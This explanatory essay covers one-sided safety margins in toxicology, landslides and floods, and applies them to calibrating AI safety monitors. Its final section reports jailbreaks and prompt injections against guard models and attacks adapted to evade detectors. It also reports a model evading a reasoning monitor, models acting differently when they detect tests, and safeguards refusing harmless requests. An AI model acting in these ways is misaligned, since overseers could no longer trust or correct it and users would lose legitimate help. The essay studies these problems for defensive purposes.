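| Factors, each at its 95% point | Point reached by the product | Chance that the true value is higher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 1 in 20 |
| 2 | 99.0% | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 1 in 460 |
| 4 | 99.95% | 1 in 2,000 |

If three factors each have a median of 3 and a 95th percentile of 10, multiplying the 95th percentiles gives 1,000, but the 95th percentile of the product is only about 217. A limit based on 1,000 is therefore 4.6 times stricter than one with a 5% chance of being too high.

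The effect is smaller if one factor varies much more than the others. If two of the three have a tenth of the spread of the third, the product reaches only the 97.5th percentile. If the factors always rise and fall together, the product stays at the 95th percentile.

### The case for a probabilistic calculation

The arithmetic above applies only if each factor is a 95% point, and the standard factors of 10 may not be. Chiu and Slob (2015), in *A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Dose–Response Assessment of Human Health Effects*, proposed giving each step a probability distribution and combining the distributions. The World Health Organization (WHO) has a spreadsheet for a simplified version of this method. The user chooses a size of effect and a share of the population, and the spreadsheet estimates the dose at which that share would have an effect of at least that size, with a confidence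 interval.

*Integration of mechanistic and repeat dose toxicity data* used it for HFPO-DA, an industrial chemical also known as GenX, with the share set at 1%. The low and high values below are the inputs, and each middle value is the geometric mean of the two.

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark dose in animals (mg/kg a day) | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| Adjustment for body size | 8.0 | 11 | 15.2 |
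| Other differences between species | 0.33 | 1 | 3 |
| Differences between people | 2.2 | 9.7 | 41.9 |

The usual factor of 10 for differences between people is close to the middle value here, so it contains almost no margin. Much of the factor of 10 for differences between species may just correct for body size, which would be needed even without uncertainty.

Dividing the middle benchmark dose by the other three middle values gives a best estimate of 0.003 mg/kg a day. Using the most cautious end of every range gives 0.0001. The probabilistic method's published lower limit, 0.0005, is between the two. The standard method gave a limit of 0.001. If the ranges are 90% intervals of lognormal distributions, the true dose has roughly a 17% chance of being below the standard limit. The standard method was therefore less cautious for this chemical than a single 95% bound.

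In this calculation, differences between people account for more than half of the variance on the log scale, so better data on those differences would help most. Because the benchmark dose accounts for about 6%, repeating the animal experiment with more animals would barely change the limit.

The EPA has not adopted a probabilistic method as standard. EFSA's scientific committee has recommended further investigation, according to *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*.

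### The dispute over EPA's limits

Stacking conservative assumptions became a political issue in the United States in April 2026, when EPA deputy administrator David Fotouhi sent a memo telling staff to review decisions based on the Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS), the agency's collection of more than 500 toxicity assessments. According to ProPublica, Fotouhi argued that stacking can produce "safe" levels far below those that occur naturally. The memo also orders disclaimers and gives EPA's separate offices a larger role in assessing risk (Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, *EPA Directed a Shift Away from Using IRIS Values*, 2026). The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) expects some uncertainty about which toxicity values apply to pending decisions.

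Fotouhi is right that stacking can make a limit much stricter than anyone intended, and that a single published number doesn't show how strict the limit is. But natural levels can be harmful. Naturally occurring arsenic in well water, for example, causes cancer. The HFPO-DA figures also show that a standard limit can be less cautious than it looks, although one chemical is weak evidence about IRIS as a whole.

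Critics of the memo think existing methods protect people too little. The UCSF Program on Reproductive Health and the Environment's *Health-Protective Chemical Policy Reform* (2025) points out that illness, genetics, poverty and exposure to several pollutants at once increase the risk from a chemical. An animal experiment with one chemical does not measure these effects, so the people most at risk may need a factor larger than 10. The EPA rejects the charge that the memo endangers anyone. Its spokeswoman told The Daily Signal that binding legal requirements still apply and that IRIS had relied on overly conservative assumptions.

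Small changes to the uncertainty factors have large effects. The California Attorney General objected to a draft EPA calculation for formaldehyde that changed these factors, among other things, and would almost double the concentration the agency considers safe to breathe for a short time.

A probabilistic calculation would let the two sides argue about a stated level of protection. Under the quantile rule, a 99.8% bound suits a regulator who thinks that setting a limit too high is about 450 times as harmful as setting it too low by the same amount. Critics could then dispute that ratio. The calculation would help less with effects that nobody has studied. EFSA applied an extra factor of 5 for trifluoroacetic acid because experiments were missing, and any probability distribution for that factor would also rest on judgement.

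## How the methods compare and what each assumes

A fair comparison gives every method the same errors to work from. Suppose a geologist has a trained model of runout and 19 past slides that the model has never seen. The errors, observed minus predicted runout in metres, are:

−40, −30, −25, −20, −15, −12, −10, −8, −5, 0, 3, 6, 10, 14, 20, 28, 40, 60, 120

A positive error is an under-prediction. Each method uses these errors to choose one margin, which the geologist adds to every new prediction. The last two columns show the results when the worst error is changed from 120 to 240 m.

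| Method | Margin | Slides past the bound | Margin with a 240 m error | Distance the worst slide then runs past the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 7 m | 7 in 19 | 13 m | 227 m |
| 90% quantile (pinball loss) | 60 m | 1 in 19 | 60 m | 180 m |
| 90% conformal | 60 m | 1 in 19 | 60 m | 180 m |
| 0.9 expectile | 45 m | 2 in 19 | 81 m | 159 m |
| LINEX, a = 0.05 per metre | 63 m | 1 in 19 | 181 m | 59 m |
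| 99% conformal | Infinite | 0 in 19 | Infinite | – |

Minimising squared error sets the margin to the average error, 7 m. The pinball loss weights a metre of shortfall nine times as heavily as a metre of overshoot. Raising the margin from 40 towards 60 m reduces the shortfall for two slides and increases the overshoot for 17, which lowers the total loss because 2 × 9 is more than 17. Above 60 m, a further increase reduces the shortfall for only one slide and increases the overshoot for 18, so 60 m is best. The conformal rule also gives 60 m, the 18th smallest error. At the 0.9 expectile, the overshoots total 809 m, nine times the combined 90 m shortfall of two slides. For LINEX, the 120 m error alone accounts for 90% of the exponential sum that determines the margin.

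Doubling the worst error doesn't change the order of the slides, so the quantile and conformal margins stay at 60 m. These two methods limit how often the prediction falls short, whereas the expectile and LINEX respond to how far it falls short. The LINEX margin almost triples. Only this margin protects a village 150 m beyond the predicted runout if the 240 m slide is real. But if someone misread a map, using it means clearing almost 120 m of extra land unnecessarily. The LINEX margin also depends heavily on a, and would be 26 m with a = 0.02 and the original errors.

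A geologist could also assume that the errors follow a particular curve. *Minimizing the Expected Value of the Asymmetric Loss* (Yamaguchi, Yamaguchi and Nishii, 2019) derives the best margin for a loss with constant rates when the errors follow a symmetric curve centred on zero, and proves that this margin lowers both the average loss and its variance. The method works with any model because it needs only the distribution of the errors. With the 9 to 1 cost ratio, a bell curve fitted to the 19 errors gives a margin of 47 m, and the more sharply peaked Laplace curve gives 39 m. Two slides run past the first margin and three run past the second. Both margins are too short because the real errors are lopsided towards long runouts. With the 240 m error, the margins rise to 77 and 50 m, so fitting a curve makes even a quantile depend on the size of the worst miss.

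### Where quantile and conformal margins part

The two 60 m margins agree partly because there are 19 slides. The pinball loss gives the 18th smallest error, since 0.9 × 19 = 17.1 rounds up to 18, and the conformal rule gives the same error, since 0.9 × 20 = 18. With 15 slides, the pinball loss would give the 14th smallest error and the conformal rule the 15th, which is the largest.

At 99%, the pinball loss gives a margin of 120 m, the largest error, whereas the conformal margin is infinite. With 19 slides, the 120 m margin fails about one time in 20, five times the nominal rate of 1%.

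Common software makes similar mistakes. The ordinary quantile function in most statistical packages interpolates between neighbouring errors, and for these 19 slides it returns 44 m. *pyconformal* (Manokhin, 2026) gives a formula for the coverage of this method, which is about 86% with 19 errors. Manokhin, who wrote a competing package, audited 13 others. Two forecasting packages use only two past errors by default and, without warning, return finite intervals labelled 90% that cover 63% to 65% of outcomes. The basic conformal routines of the four main libraries met their target in every test.

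Quantile and conformal methods also differ when the margin has to vary. Suppose the nine errors from −15 to 10 m came from low slopes and the other ten from high slopes. A single 60 m margin exceeds every low-slope error by at least 50 m but is too small for one of the ten high slopes. Calibrating each group separately gives conformal margins of 10 m for low slopes and 120 m for high ones. Minimizing the pinball loss also gives 10 m for low slopes, but for high slopes every margin from 60 to 120 m has the same loss, so a quantile model could give 60 m.

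Grouping fails if the margin needed rises smoothly with the height of the slope, because hardly any two slides share a height. A quantile model can learn this relationship but has no coverage guarantee, so conformalized quantile regression combines it with conformal calibration.

The third difference appears when people judge a model on the data they used to fit it. With 19 slides and 19 free coefficients, a model can usually reproduce every runout exactly, which leaves both the errors and the margin at zero. Milder overfitting also shrinks the errors and the margin, but by less. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2025), in *Correcting the Coverage Bias of Quantile Regression*, fitted 90% quantiles to 300 simulated cases using a model of the correct form. With one input, about 10% of new outcomes exceeded the quantile, as intended. With 15 or 30 inputs the rate was visibly too high, and with 90 it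 was more than double the target. *Understanding the Under-Coverage Bias in Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) had already proved that this bias occurs even when the linear model is correct, and traced it mainly to errors in estimating the coefficients.

Holding slides out for calibration corrects the bias but leaves fewer for training. Gibbs and colleagues instead leave out one case at a time and check whether the quantile fitted to the others covers it. They found a way to do this for every case with the computation of a single fit. They then raise the quantile level until the left-out cases have the right coverage. This worked with up to about one input per ten cases. With more inputs, even a level close to 100% covered too few cases, and they also had to limit the size of the coefficients. Their theoretical results hold only as the data grow, whereas the split conformal guarantee holds for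 any sample size.

That guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets, and with only 19 slides the actual coverage can differ noticeably from the average. If slides are independent, a geologist who takes the 18th of 19 errors has a 42% chance of getting a margin that covers less than 90% of future slides, and an 8% chance of one that covers less than 80%. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) note in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that this variation shrinks with the square root of the number of calibration cases, so halving it takes four times as many slides. They also warn that applied researchers sometimes misread average coverage as a guarantee for each individual case.

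### What each method needs

| Method | Input | Guarantee | Data needed | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile regression | Cost ratio or quantile level | Right rate of under-prediction as data grow, if the model has the right form | Many more cases than inputs, with several beyond the quantile | Overfits and falls short too often; ignores how far |
| Expectile regression | Weights for the two directions | None on frequency; balances total shortfall against total overshoot | Enough cases to estimate the average size of large errors | Users mistake its level for a quantile |
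| LINEX | The number a | None on frequency; lowest average loss if the tail is thin | Enough extreme cases to estimate an exponential average | One extreme or faulty case dominates; infinite for heavy tails |
| Split conformal | Any model, calibration set, tolerated error rate | Average coverage at any sample size, given exchangeability | At least 9 calibration cases for 90%, 99 for 99% | Infinite with too few cases; too low after a shift or in some groups |
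| Conformalized quantile regression | Quantile model, calibration set, tolerated error rate | Same as split conformal | Same, plus enough training cases to learn how the margin varies | Same, though usually with smaller gaps between groups |
| Extreme conformal | Same, plus a curve for the largest errors | Coverage approaches the target as data grow | Enough large errors to fit the curve | The curve has the wrong shape |
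| Conformal risk control | Map model, labelled scenes, limit on the average loss | Average loss within the limit, given exchangeability | At least 9 scenes for a 10% limit | Flags everything when the model is poor |
| Escalation with overdose control | Prior, dose-toxicity curve, tolerated chance of overdose | Chance of overdose within the limit, if the prior and curve are right | None at the start | Overdoses patients when the drug is more toxic than the prior suggests |

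Quantile regression has no formal minimum sample size, but a small dataset still limits which quantiles it can estimate well. *Empirical Relationship for Geomagnetically Induced Currents (GIC) and Solar Wind Conditions* (2026) estimates an upper bound on the currents that solar storms drive through power grids. Grid operators care about the worst case, but the data cover only nine storms. The researchers considered the values for the 95% quantile unrealistic, so they used the 80% quantile instead. A conformal method that counted each storm as one case would have returned an infinite 95% bound, because it needs at least 19 cases for a finite one. Similarly, the flood model *QDeepGR4J* (2025) detects floods of the size expected every three or five years well, but does worse on the rarer seven-year and ten-year floods.

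### Published comparisons

Romano and colleagues ran the broadest direct comparison, testing ten methods on 11 standard data sets with 20 random splits of each. They aimed for two-sided intervals with 90% coverage. The four methods below all use neural networks, and the interval lengths are multiples of the average size of the outcome.

| Method | Coverage | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Quantile regression alone | 88.5% | 1.49 |
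| Split conformal, constant width | 89.9% | 2.16 |
| Split conformal, width scaled to the expected error | 90.0% | 1.81 |
| Conformalized quantile regression | 90.1% | 1.40 |

The combined method had the shortest intervals, even though it held back half of its training data for calibration and quantile regression alone did not. One reason is that Romano and colleagues also tuned the combined method's quantile levels. The 88.5% coverage is close to the target, but this is an average. The paper cites other work in which quantile networks with a 95% target had coverage ranging from 95% to well below 50%, depending on their settings.

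The most relevant result for hazards is that controlling errors on each side separately lengthened the combined method's intervals from 1.40 to 1.58, or 13%, at about the same overall coverage. The one-sided bound described for landslides avoids this increase.

Constant margins do worst when conditions vary. *An Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Mathematical-Machine-Learning Model for Smart Irrigation Decision Support* (2026) predicts soil moisture a day ahead with 90% intervals. Constant-width conformal intervals covered 90.6% of outcomes in dry conditions but only 74.4% in wet ones. Conformalized quantile regression covered 88.6% and 86.4%, with intervals more than twice as wide in wet conditions as in dry ones. Overall coverage was below 90% for both methods (82.6% and 87.5%), which suggests that the calibration and test periods differed. For forecasts one to three hours ahead, constant-width intervals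 did as well as conformalized quantile regression. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) found in simulations that conformalized quantile regression can miss its target for some kinds of cases even when its average coverage is exact.

van Nieuwkoop and Mehrkanoon (2026), in *Beyond MSE*, compared losses on a weather hazard. They trained the same network on radar images of rain over the Netherlands to predict the next hour, changing only the loss and the number of outputs. One version predicted the median, the 90% quantile and the 95% quantile together. The table gives results for rain of at least 20 mm an hour. The last column follows from the other two.

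| Output | Heavy rain detected | Alerts that were false | False alerts per 1,000 pixels of heavy rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 5% | 87% | About 350 |
| Absolute error | 4% | 87% | About 280 |
| Median | 8% | 80% | About 300 |
| 90% quantile | 28% | 86% | About 1,700 |
| 95% quantile | 38% | 89% | About 3,000 |

Moving from squared error to the 95% quantile raised detection sevenfold. The share of false alerts barely changed, but their number rose almost ninefold because the network flagged much more area. Even with the 95% quantile, the network missed most of the heavy rain, though as with the longest landslides, this alone does not prove that the quantile was wrong.

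The network that learned the upper quantiles as well as the median had an 8.6% lower squared error in its median forecast than the network trained on squared error. Van Nieuwkoop and Mehrkanoon suggest that learning the extra outputs improved the shared parts of the network.

Scoring every method on symmetric error favours methods that predict the centre of the distribution. *Climate Adaptation-Aware Flood Prediction for Coastal Cities Using Deep Learning* (2025) compared several losses this way and found the pinball loss among the worst, with an error of 0.85 at τ = 0.25 and 0.43 at τ = 0.5. A model trained at τ = 0.25 is meant to under-predict three times in four, so a poor score on a symmetric measure is expected. The result at τ = 0.5 is stronger evidence against the loss, because that model is trained to predict the median and still did worse than the alternatives. Fairer measures for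 an upper bound are the pinball loss at the intended level, coverage, and the average overshoot.

### Should forecasters leave caution to others?

Many forecasters object to building caution into a prediction. They think scientists should publish an unbiased probability distribution and let the people who bear the consequences decide how careful to be. Gneiting sets out the formal basis for this view, which is that the best decision, given a distribution and a loss function, is the one with the lowest expected loss. Users with different loss functions can therefore make different decisions from the same forecast.

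If the geologist publishes the best estimate and the list of errors for the 19 slopes, each user can choose a suitable margin. A family that considers a miss nine times as bad as an equal overshoot can add 60 m. A hospital that puts the ratio at 19 to 1 can add 120 m, and a farmer deciding where to store hay, who considers both errors equally bad, can add nothing. If the geologist publishes only the estimate plus 60 m, neither the hospital nor the farmer can work out the right margin. The hospital may also add its own safety margin without knowing that the number already includes one. Exposure limits for chemicals can end up stricter than anyone intended in the same way.

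The dangerous direction of error may differ between users. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (Raeth and Ludwig, 2025) considers farmers protecting crops from frost and officials protecting people from heat. The farmers lose their crops if the temperature forecast is too high, and the officials fail to act if it is too low, so no single cautious forecast serves both groups.

Earthquake scientists have formally recommended this separation. Jordan (2013), in *The Value, Protocols, and Scientific Ethics of Earthquake Forecasting*, reports an international commission's advice that scientists should estimate the hazard and that civil protection authorities and individuals should make the decisions. The chance of a large earthquake in the coming days or weeks rarely exceeds a few percent, even when it is hundreds of times higher than usual, so whether to act depends almost entirely on costs.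 Jordan, Marzocchi and colleagues (2014), in *Operational earthquake forecasting can enhance earthquake preparedness*, likewise call for a complete description of the hazard. *Forecast Hedging and Calibration* (2022) adds that separation lets a forecasting team concentrate on its models and a decision team on changing costs, without either having to master the other's work.

Raeth and Ludwig note that a forecast distribution accurate enough to serve every user is difficult to achieve and to verify. *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (2026) found that the original ranges from AI weather models usually covered too few outcomes. Conformal correction brought coverage close to its target, with little change in the overall score. Buchweitz and colleagues show that, under some of the scores forecasters use to train and rank distributions,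 a forecaster can sometimes do better by hedging than by reporting an honest forecast when conditions shift. A bound requires only one quantile to be right, and people can check that quantile by counting how often the bound fails.

Many users also cannot state their loss function. Raeth and Ludwig looked for real weather decisions already written as cost functions and found none, possibly because such functions are commercially or politically sensitive. They had to invent plausible ones. *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (2014) observes that people often do not know their own loss function, and that working out expected losses takes a lot of mental effort. Giving users a suitable quantile removes most of that effort.

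Some users don't need the full distribution. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes people who want the best average result from people who want a result that is acceptable with, say, 90% probability. Calibrated probabilities suit the first group. For the second, the paper proves that a well-designed set of possible outcomes contains all the information needed, and that the best rule is to choose the action whose worst result within the set is least bad. If the predicted runout is 260 m and the bound is 320 m, a family living 300 m from the slope should leave, because a slide within the bound could hit the house, but a family at 330 m can stay.

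This proof applies only to people with that goal. The family at 330 m still faces up to a 10% chance that the slide passes the bound, and the rule does not account for what happens if it does. Hullman and colleagues object that a set does not show which of its outcomes are more likely, and that planning for the worst outcome in it may not suit the decision.

The two positions can be reconciled if forecasters label a 90% quantile as such, because it misleads only when presented as the best estimate. The people at risk, or an authority acting for them, could reasonably choose the level, while forecasters calculate and check the bound. Forecasters can publish the best estimate and several other quantiles alongside it, as the Dutch rain network does. This still requires cooperation. Jordan concedes that most countries do not meet the commission's standards, and the forecasters interviewed for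 *Good intentions, unintended consequences* (2024) considered preventing harm a responsibility they share with decision-makers.

### Five assumptions

Whoever sets the level, one-sided constraints work as intended only under five conditions. The hazard cases meet some of them much better than others.

1. **New cases resemble the calibration cases.** This is the condition that fails most often. Rock avalanches run further in western Canada than in Norway, the Aare's floods have grown, and flood maps calibrated elsewhere missed too much water in Somalia and Nigeria. *Flood Risk Follows Valleys, Not Grids* (2026) maps flash-flood risk in the Indian state of Himachal Pradesh. Its conformal sets aimed for 90% coverage and reached 82.9% the following year. Coverage was 96.3% in areas the model rated as low risk, but only 45.3% in high-risk areas and 59.3% in very high-risk ones.

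2. **People observe and label enough outcomes.** Daily river flows easily meet this condition at ordinary confidence levels. Large landslides, solar storms and harmful flash floods do not. Labels can also be wrong. The Himachal Pradesh study attributes its poor coverage in high-risk areas to radar labels that record seasonal changes in the ground instead of individual floods. That is plausible, but low-risk areas could also have hidden the failures in the average, as small slopes can for landslides. In drug trials, side effects that appear after the observation period make a dose look safer than it is.

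3. **Everyone agrees which direction is dangerous.** For landslides, floods and wildfires this is clear, since nobody dies because a slide stopped short. It is less clear in cancer trials, where too low a dose can leave a tumour untreated. Temperature forecasts fail the condition outright unless the forecaster makes a separate bound for each use.

4. **Over-prediction has a known and bearable cost.** A barrier or an evacuation has a price that a planner can estimate. The indirect costs are much harder to pin down. Researchers disagree about how much false alarms reduce trust, and a very large evacuation zone can trap people on crowded roads. Flood maps that flag every pixel fail this condition completely, because nobody can evacuate an entire region on every warning.

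5. **The thing predicted does not react to the prediction.** A slope does not change its behaviour because a geologist has drawn a line below it, and a chemical does not become more toxic because a regulator has set a limit. People can still create a reaction. If the operators of a lake lower it after a flood forecast, the river downstream may stay below the predicted level, and the record will show an over-prediction. A forecaster who recalibrates on such records without allowing for the operators' response will shrink the margin, and the next forecast may be too low to make them act.

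## AI safety monitors that limit the share of harmful outputs missed

An AI safety monitor scores what an AI system writes or does, such as an answer, a conversation or a planned action. If the score reaches a threshold, the system refuses, stops, or sends the case to a human reviewer. The monitor is often a guard model, a second AI model trained to recognise harmful content. The dangerous error is letting a harmful output through, and the miss rate is the share of harmful outputs that score below the threshold.

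Setting this threshold has the same form as setting one for a flood map, and a lower threshold again trades fewer misses for more false alarms. A map can miss part of a flood, whereas a monitor either flags a transcript or misses it, so conformal risk control becomes a matter of counting. With n labelled harmful transcripts and a limit α on the miss rate, the developer uses the highest threshold for which

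(transcripts missed + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

Suppose the developer has 200 labelled harmful transcripts and allows a 5% miss rate. Missing nine of them gives 10/201, just under 5%, but missing ten gives 11/201, which is over the limit. The threshold is therefore the 10th lowest score, which leaves nine transcripts below it. A limit of 0.1% needs at least 999 harmful transcripts, because with fewer, the 1 added to the number of misses puts the rate over the limit even if the monitor misses none. With exactly 999, the monitor has to flag every one of them.

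Harmless transcripts aren't used in this calculation, but they determine how much work the monitor creates for reviewers. Suppose an AI system produces a million transcripts a day, 100 of them harmful, and the monitor misses 5% of the harmful ones and flags 2% of the harmless ones. Reviewers then receive about 95 harmful transcripts and 20,000 harmless ones, so they read about 210 transcripts for each harmful one. If they wrongly clear 10% of the harmful transcripts they read, the overall miss rate rises from 5% to 14.5%, even though the monitor itself still meets its 5% limit.

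Test results can understate this workload because harmful cases make up a far larger share of test sets than of real traffic. *NEXUS* (2026) describes a monitor that checks the plans of AI agents before they act. Its test set had 103 unsafe plans and 25 safe ones. The monitor caught 97 of the unsafe plans and flagged one safe plan, so 99% of its alarms were correct. If it had the same error rates on the million transcripts, it would flag about 40,000 harmless ones, and only about 0.2% of its alarms would be correct. All six unsafe plans it missed were in the most severe class, which the overall miss rate of 6% doesn't show.

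### What the published guarantees achieve

Some guarantees limit false alarms instead of misses. *ConformalGuard* (2026) sorts emails into four tiers, from automatic clearing to automatic blocking. It limits how many legitimate emails end up in the stricter tiers, but not how much phishing gets through. In a test where 2% of emails were phishing, conformal calibration cut false alarms from 83 to 58 per 10,000 emails, which saves reviewers time.

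Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) show in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* that the same procedure can limit either misses or false alarms. They knew of no earlier monitoring tool for language models with a guaranteed miss rate. They tested the miss limit on maths problems, where the "unsafe" outputs were wrong solutions and a second model scored each step. The miss rate stayed within its limits, but strict limits caused many false alarms. Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of the problems, had more false alarms than a Mistral model that solved 26%. This may be because a stronger model's mistakes look more like correct work.

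The quality of the score matters more than the statistical method. When Schirmer and colleagues allowed about 30% false alarms, a scoring model built for maths caught over 90% of the Mistral model's wrong solutions. A score based on the Mistral model's own confidence in its words, which needs no separate scoring model, caught about half. In conversations where people had tried to draw out harmful answers, a general guard model never caught as many as 80% of the harmful answers.

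A harmful request can build up over several turns, so *Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) scores a conversation after every turn and ends it the first time the score crosses the threshold. A harmful conversation counts as caught only if it ends before the user sees an unsafe reply. Each conversation supplies one calibration case regardless of how many turns it has, just as each landslide supplies one regardless of how many steps the researchers record.

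Zhang and colleagues had AI models attack other AI models with 13 known strategies to get enough data, and they also used attacks written by people. They found no violation of the guarantee in any of 78 combinations of data, setting and guard model. On one data set, 60 calibration conversations gave nearly the same results as 416.

The false alarms varied much more. When Zhang and colleagues set the threshold to stop 5% of harmless conversations, the monitor missed 3% and 13% of the attacks in two data sets written by AI models, but 47% in a third written by people. In all three, the researchers had instructed the target model to comply with requests. The harmless conversations also came from different sources, so the authorship of the attacks may not explain the whole gap. A developer who calibrated the threshold to miss at most 5% of the human-written attacks would have to stop far more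 than 5% of harmless conversations.

Many commercial models return only a verdict, "block" or "allow", and no score, so there is no threshold to adjust. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, vary the model's written instructions instead. They count the attacks missed under each set of instructions on held-out data and calculate an upper confidence bound on the miss rate. Among the sets whose bound is within the permitted miss rate, they choose the one that lets through the most harmless requests. This is the aim of Neyman-Pearson classification, which keeps one error rate below a limit and minimizes the other.

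Trying many instructions on the same data makes it more likely that one passes by luck, so Jawad and colleagues make each test stricter. Their guarantee should hold for at least 90% of possible calibration sets, not only on average. The table shows results for the model gpt-5.4-mini on two collections of prompt injections, which are attempts to slip instructions to an AI system through its input. The last row shows results for an ordinary optimiser with no limit on misses.

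| Limit on missed attacks | BIPIA: attacks missed | BIPIA: harmless requests blocked | Deepset: attacks missed | Deepset: harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 22% | 4% | 6% |
| 20% | 14% | 15% | 5% | 1% |
| 30% | 18% | 11% | 9% | 0% |
| None | 40% | 5% | 15% | 0% |

With a 10% limit on missed attacks in BIPIA, the chosen instructions missed only 1% but blocked more than a fifth of harmless requests. Much of that caution was unnecessary, but developers cannot identify the instructions that only just meet the limit from a limited number of labelled attacks. In four of 12 settings, a simpler version that tested 20 prewritten sets of instructions found none that met the limit. It then returned nothing, so the developer at least knows that the monitor is not ready.

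*Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) uses two thresholds and leaves the cases between them undecided, so it can limit both error rates among the rest. A monitor could send the undecided cases to people. Similarly, *Taming Variability* (Pang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal risk control to choose whether to release a model's output, withhold it or escalate it. Both approaches require more human work as more cases are sent to people.

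*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) calculates an upper bound on the risk of a model's outputs that holds with high probability. It measures risk as a guard model's estimated probability that an output is unsafe. If the guard model rates a harmful answer 98% safe, that answer adds only 0.02 to the measured risk, so the bound can be correct while many harmful answers get through. Limiting the share of harmful outputs that are actually missed requires labels that do not come from the monitor.

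### Figures from AI companies

Anthropic has published results for two generations of the classifiers that guard its Claude models. The first generation reduced the success rate of jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model answer requests it should refuse, from 86% to 4.4%, according to an Anthropic post relayed in Blockchain.News' *Anthropic Reports Classifiers Cut Claude Jailbreak Rate from 86% to 4.4%* (2026). *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first generation also raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations sampled from real use, and computing costs by 23.7%.

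In the newer system, described in Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, a lightweight probe of the model's internal activity screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. This adds about 1% to the computation required. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, 2026) reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on real traffic. People spent over 1,700 hours trying to defeat the system, and no attack got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give.

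If the monitor in the review example flagged harmless transcripts at that refusal rate, 0.05%, and still caught 95 of the 100 harmful ones, reviewers would read about 600 transcripts a day instead of 20,000, and 16% of those they read would be harmful.

But none of these figures is a guaranteed miss rate. The 4.4% describes one set of test attacks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* mainly measures robustness by the number of serious vulnerabilities found per thousand test queries, which depends on the testers' skill. This result is good evidence that the new system is harder to defeat than the old one, but it doesn't measure the share of harmful outputs missed in real use.

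Refusal rates also depend on what the company counts. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* reports that safeguards on Anthropic's later model Claude Fable 5 triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, sometimes on harmless requests. Even a rate near 5% would not necessarily be 100 times worse than 0.05%, because a session can contain many exchanges and some triggers were presumably justified. If each exchange had an independent 0.05% chance of a refusal, about 5% of sessions with 100 exchanges would include at least one.

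### Which of the five assumptions hold

**The burden of false alarms is known and bearable.** Monitors probably meet this condition best. A developer can count refusals, review hours and computing costs within days, whereas a flood service may wait years to learn how residents react to false alarms. The burden is bearable only if the monitor separates harmful from harmless cases well, as the 47% miss rate on human-written attacks shows.

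**People don't always agree which direction of error is dangerous.** Few would object if a monitor wrongly blocked a request that looked like weapon-making. There is less agreement about medicine and computer security, where experts need detailed answers and a refusal can delay useful work. A scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling was among those who reported problems with Claude Fable 5's safeguards. Overly cautious errors in these fields can hurt people, as they can in cancer trials, so a developer may need different limits for different topics or users.

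**The limit depends on new cases resembling the calibration cases.** Harmful transcripts are rare in real use, so developers often have to create them in tests. To see what happens when attacks change, Zhang and colleagues calibrated a monitor on ten attack strategies and tested it on three others. The monitor usually stayed within its limit but sometimes exceeded it. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tests classifiers of malicious prompts on data sets left out of their training, and warns that a classifier whose accuracy drops only slightly on these data sets may still be unsafe in use.

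A new version of the AI system can break the assumption even if its users stay the same, because its harmful outputs may look different from the old version's. According to the news site Forkast, a monitor that reads only a model's written reasoning caught nearly all of one OpenAI model's attempts to evade oversight when told to, but under 11% of those by its successor, GPT-6 Astra. A threshold set on the older model's transcripts would have been almost useless for the newer one. Jawad and colleagues point out that replacing the guard model also cancels the guarantee, because the new guard model's scores mean something different.

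If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, harmful transcripts from tests don't represent those from real use, and collecting more test transcripts will not fix the mismatch. Forkast reports that the testing organisation Apollo Research found signs that GPT-6 Astra recognised it was being tested in 41.1% of samples at high reasoning effort. OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, as quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, reports more such signs in that model. OpenAI acknowledges in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that seeing no failures in its tests does not establish that the model is reliable elsewhere.

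**The thing predicted does not react.** Monitors fail this condition most clearly. People who want a harmful answer can learn what a monitor blocks and change their requests, whereas a river does not respond to a flood map. The calibration transcripts come from people who had not yet encountered this threshold, and the new ones come from people responding to it, so the two groups are not exchangeable, however carefully the developer drew the calibration sample.

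Adapting attacks can greatly reduce the share that a monitor flags. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) describes a detector that ranked unsafe inputs well on a fixed test set but, at its working threshold, flagged none of the inputs adapted to evade it. In *False Floors* (2026), adapting attacks to a particular model lowered the share flagged on only one of five models, but that share was already zero on three of the others.

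Escalating cases to people does not solve this, because the same kind of score decides which cases people see. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) tested a rule that lets a group of models answer alone only when a conformal set contains a single answer. It calibrated the rule on ordinary questions and then added misleading social pressure. When the pressure turned a right answer into a wrong one, the rule let the models give the wrong answer without consulting anyone 12.1% of the time. Raising the coverage target from 90% to 95% reduced this to 1.9%, but coverage on the most affected questions was still 21 percentage points below the target.

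**Observing and labeling enough outcomes** is harder for AI safety monitors than for flood prediction. Anyone can see which land a flood covered, but the harmful outputs a monitor misses look like ordinary traffic, and nobody reads them. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, notes that labels rarely arrive in real time, so periodic checks may find a failing classifier only after days or weeks.

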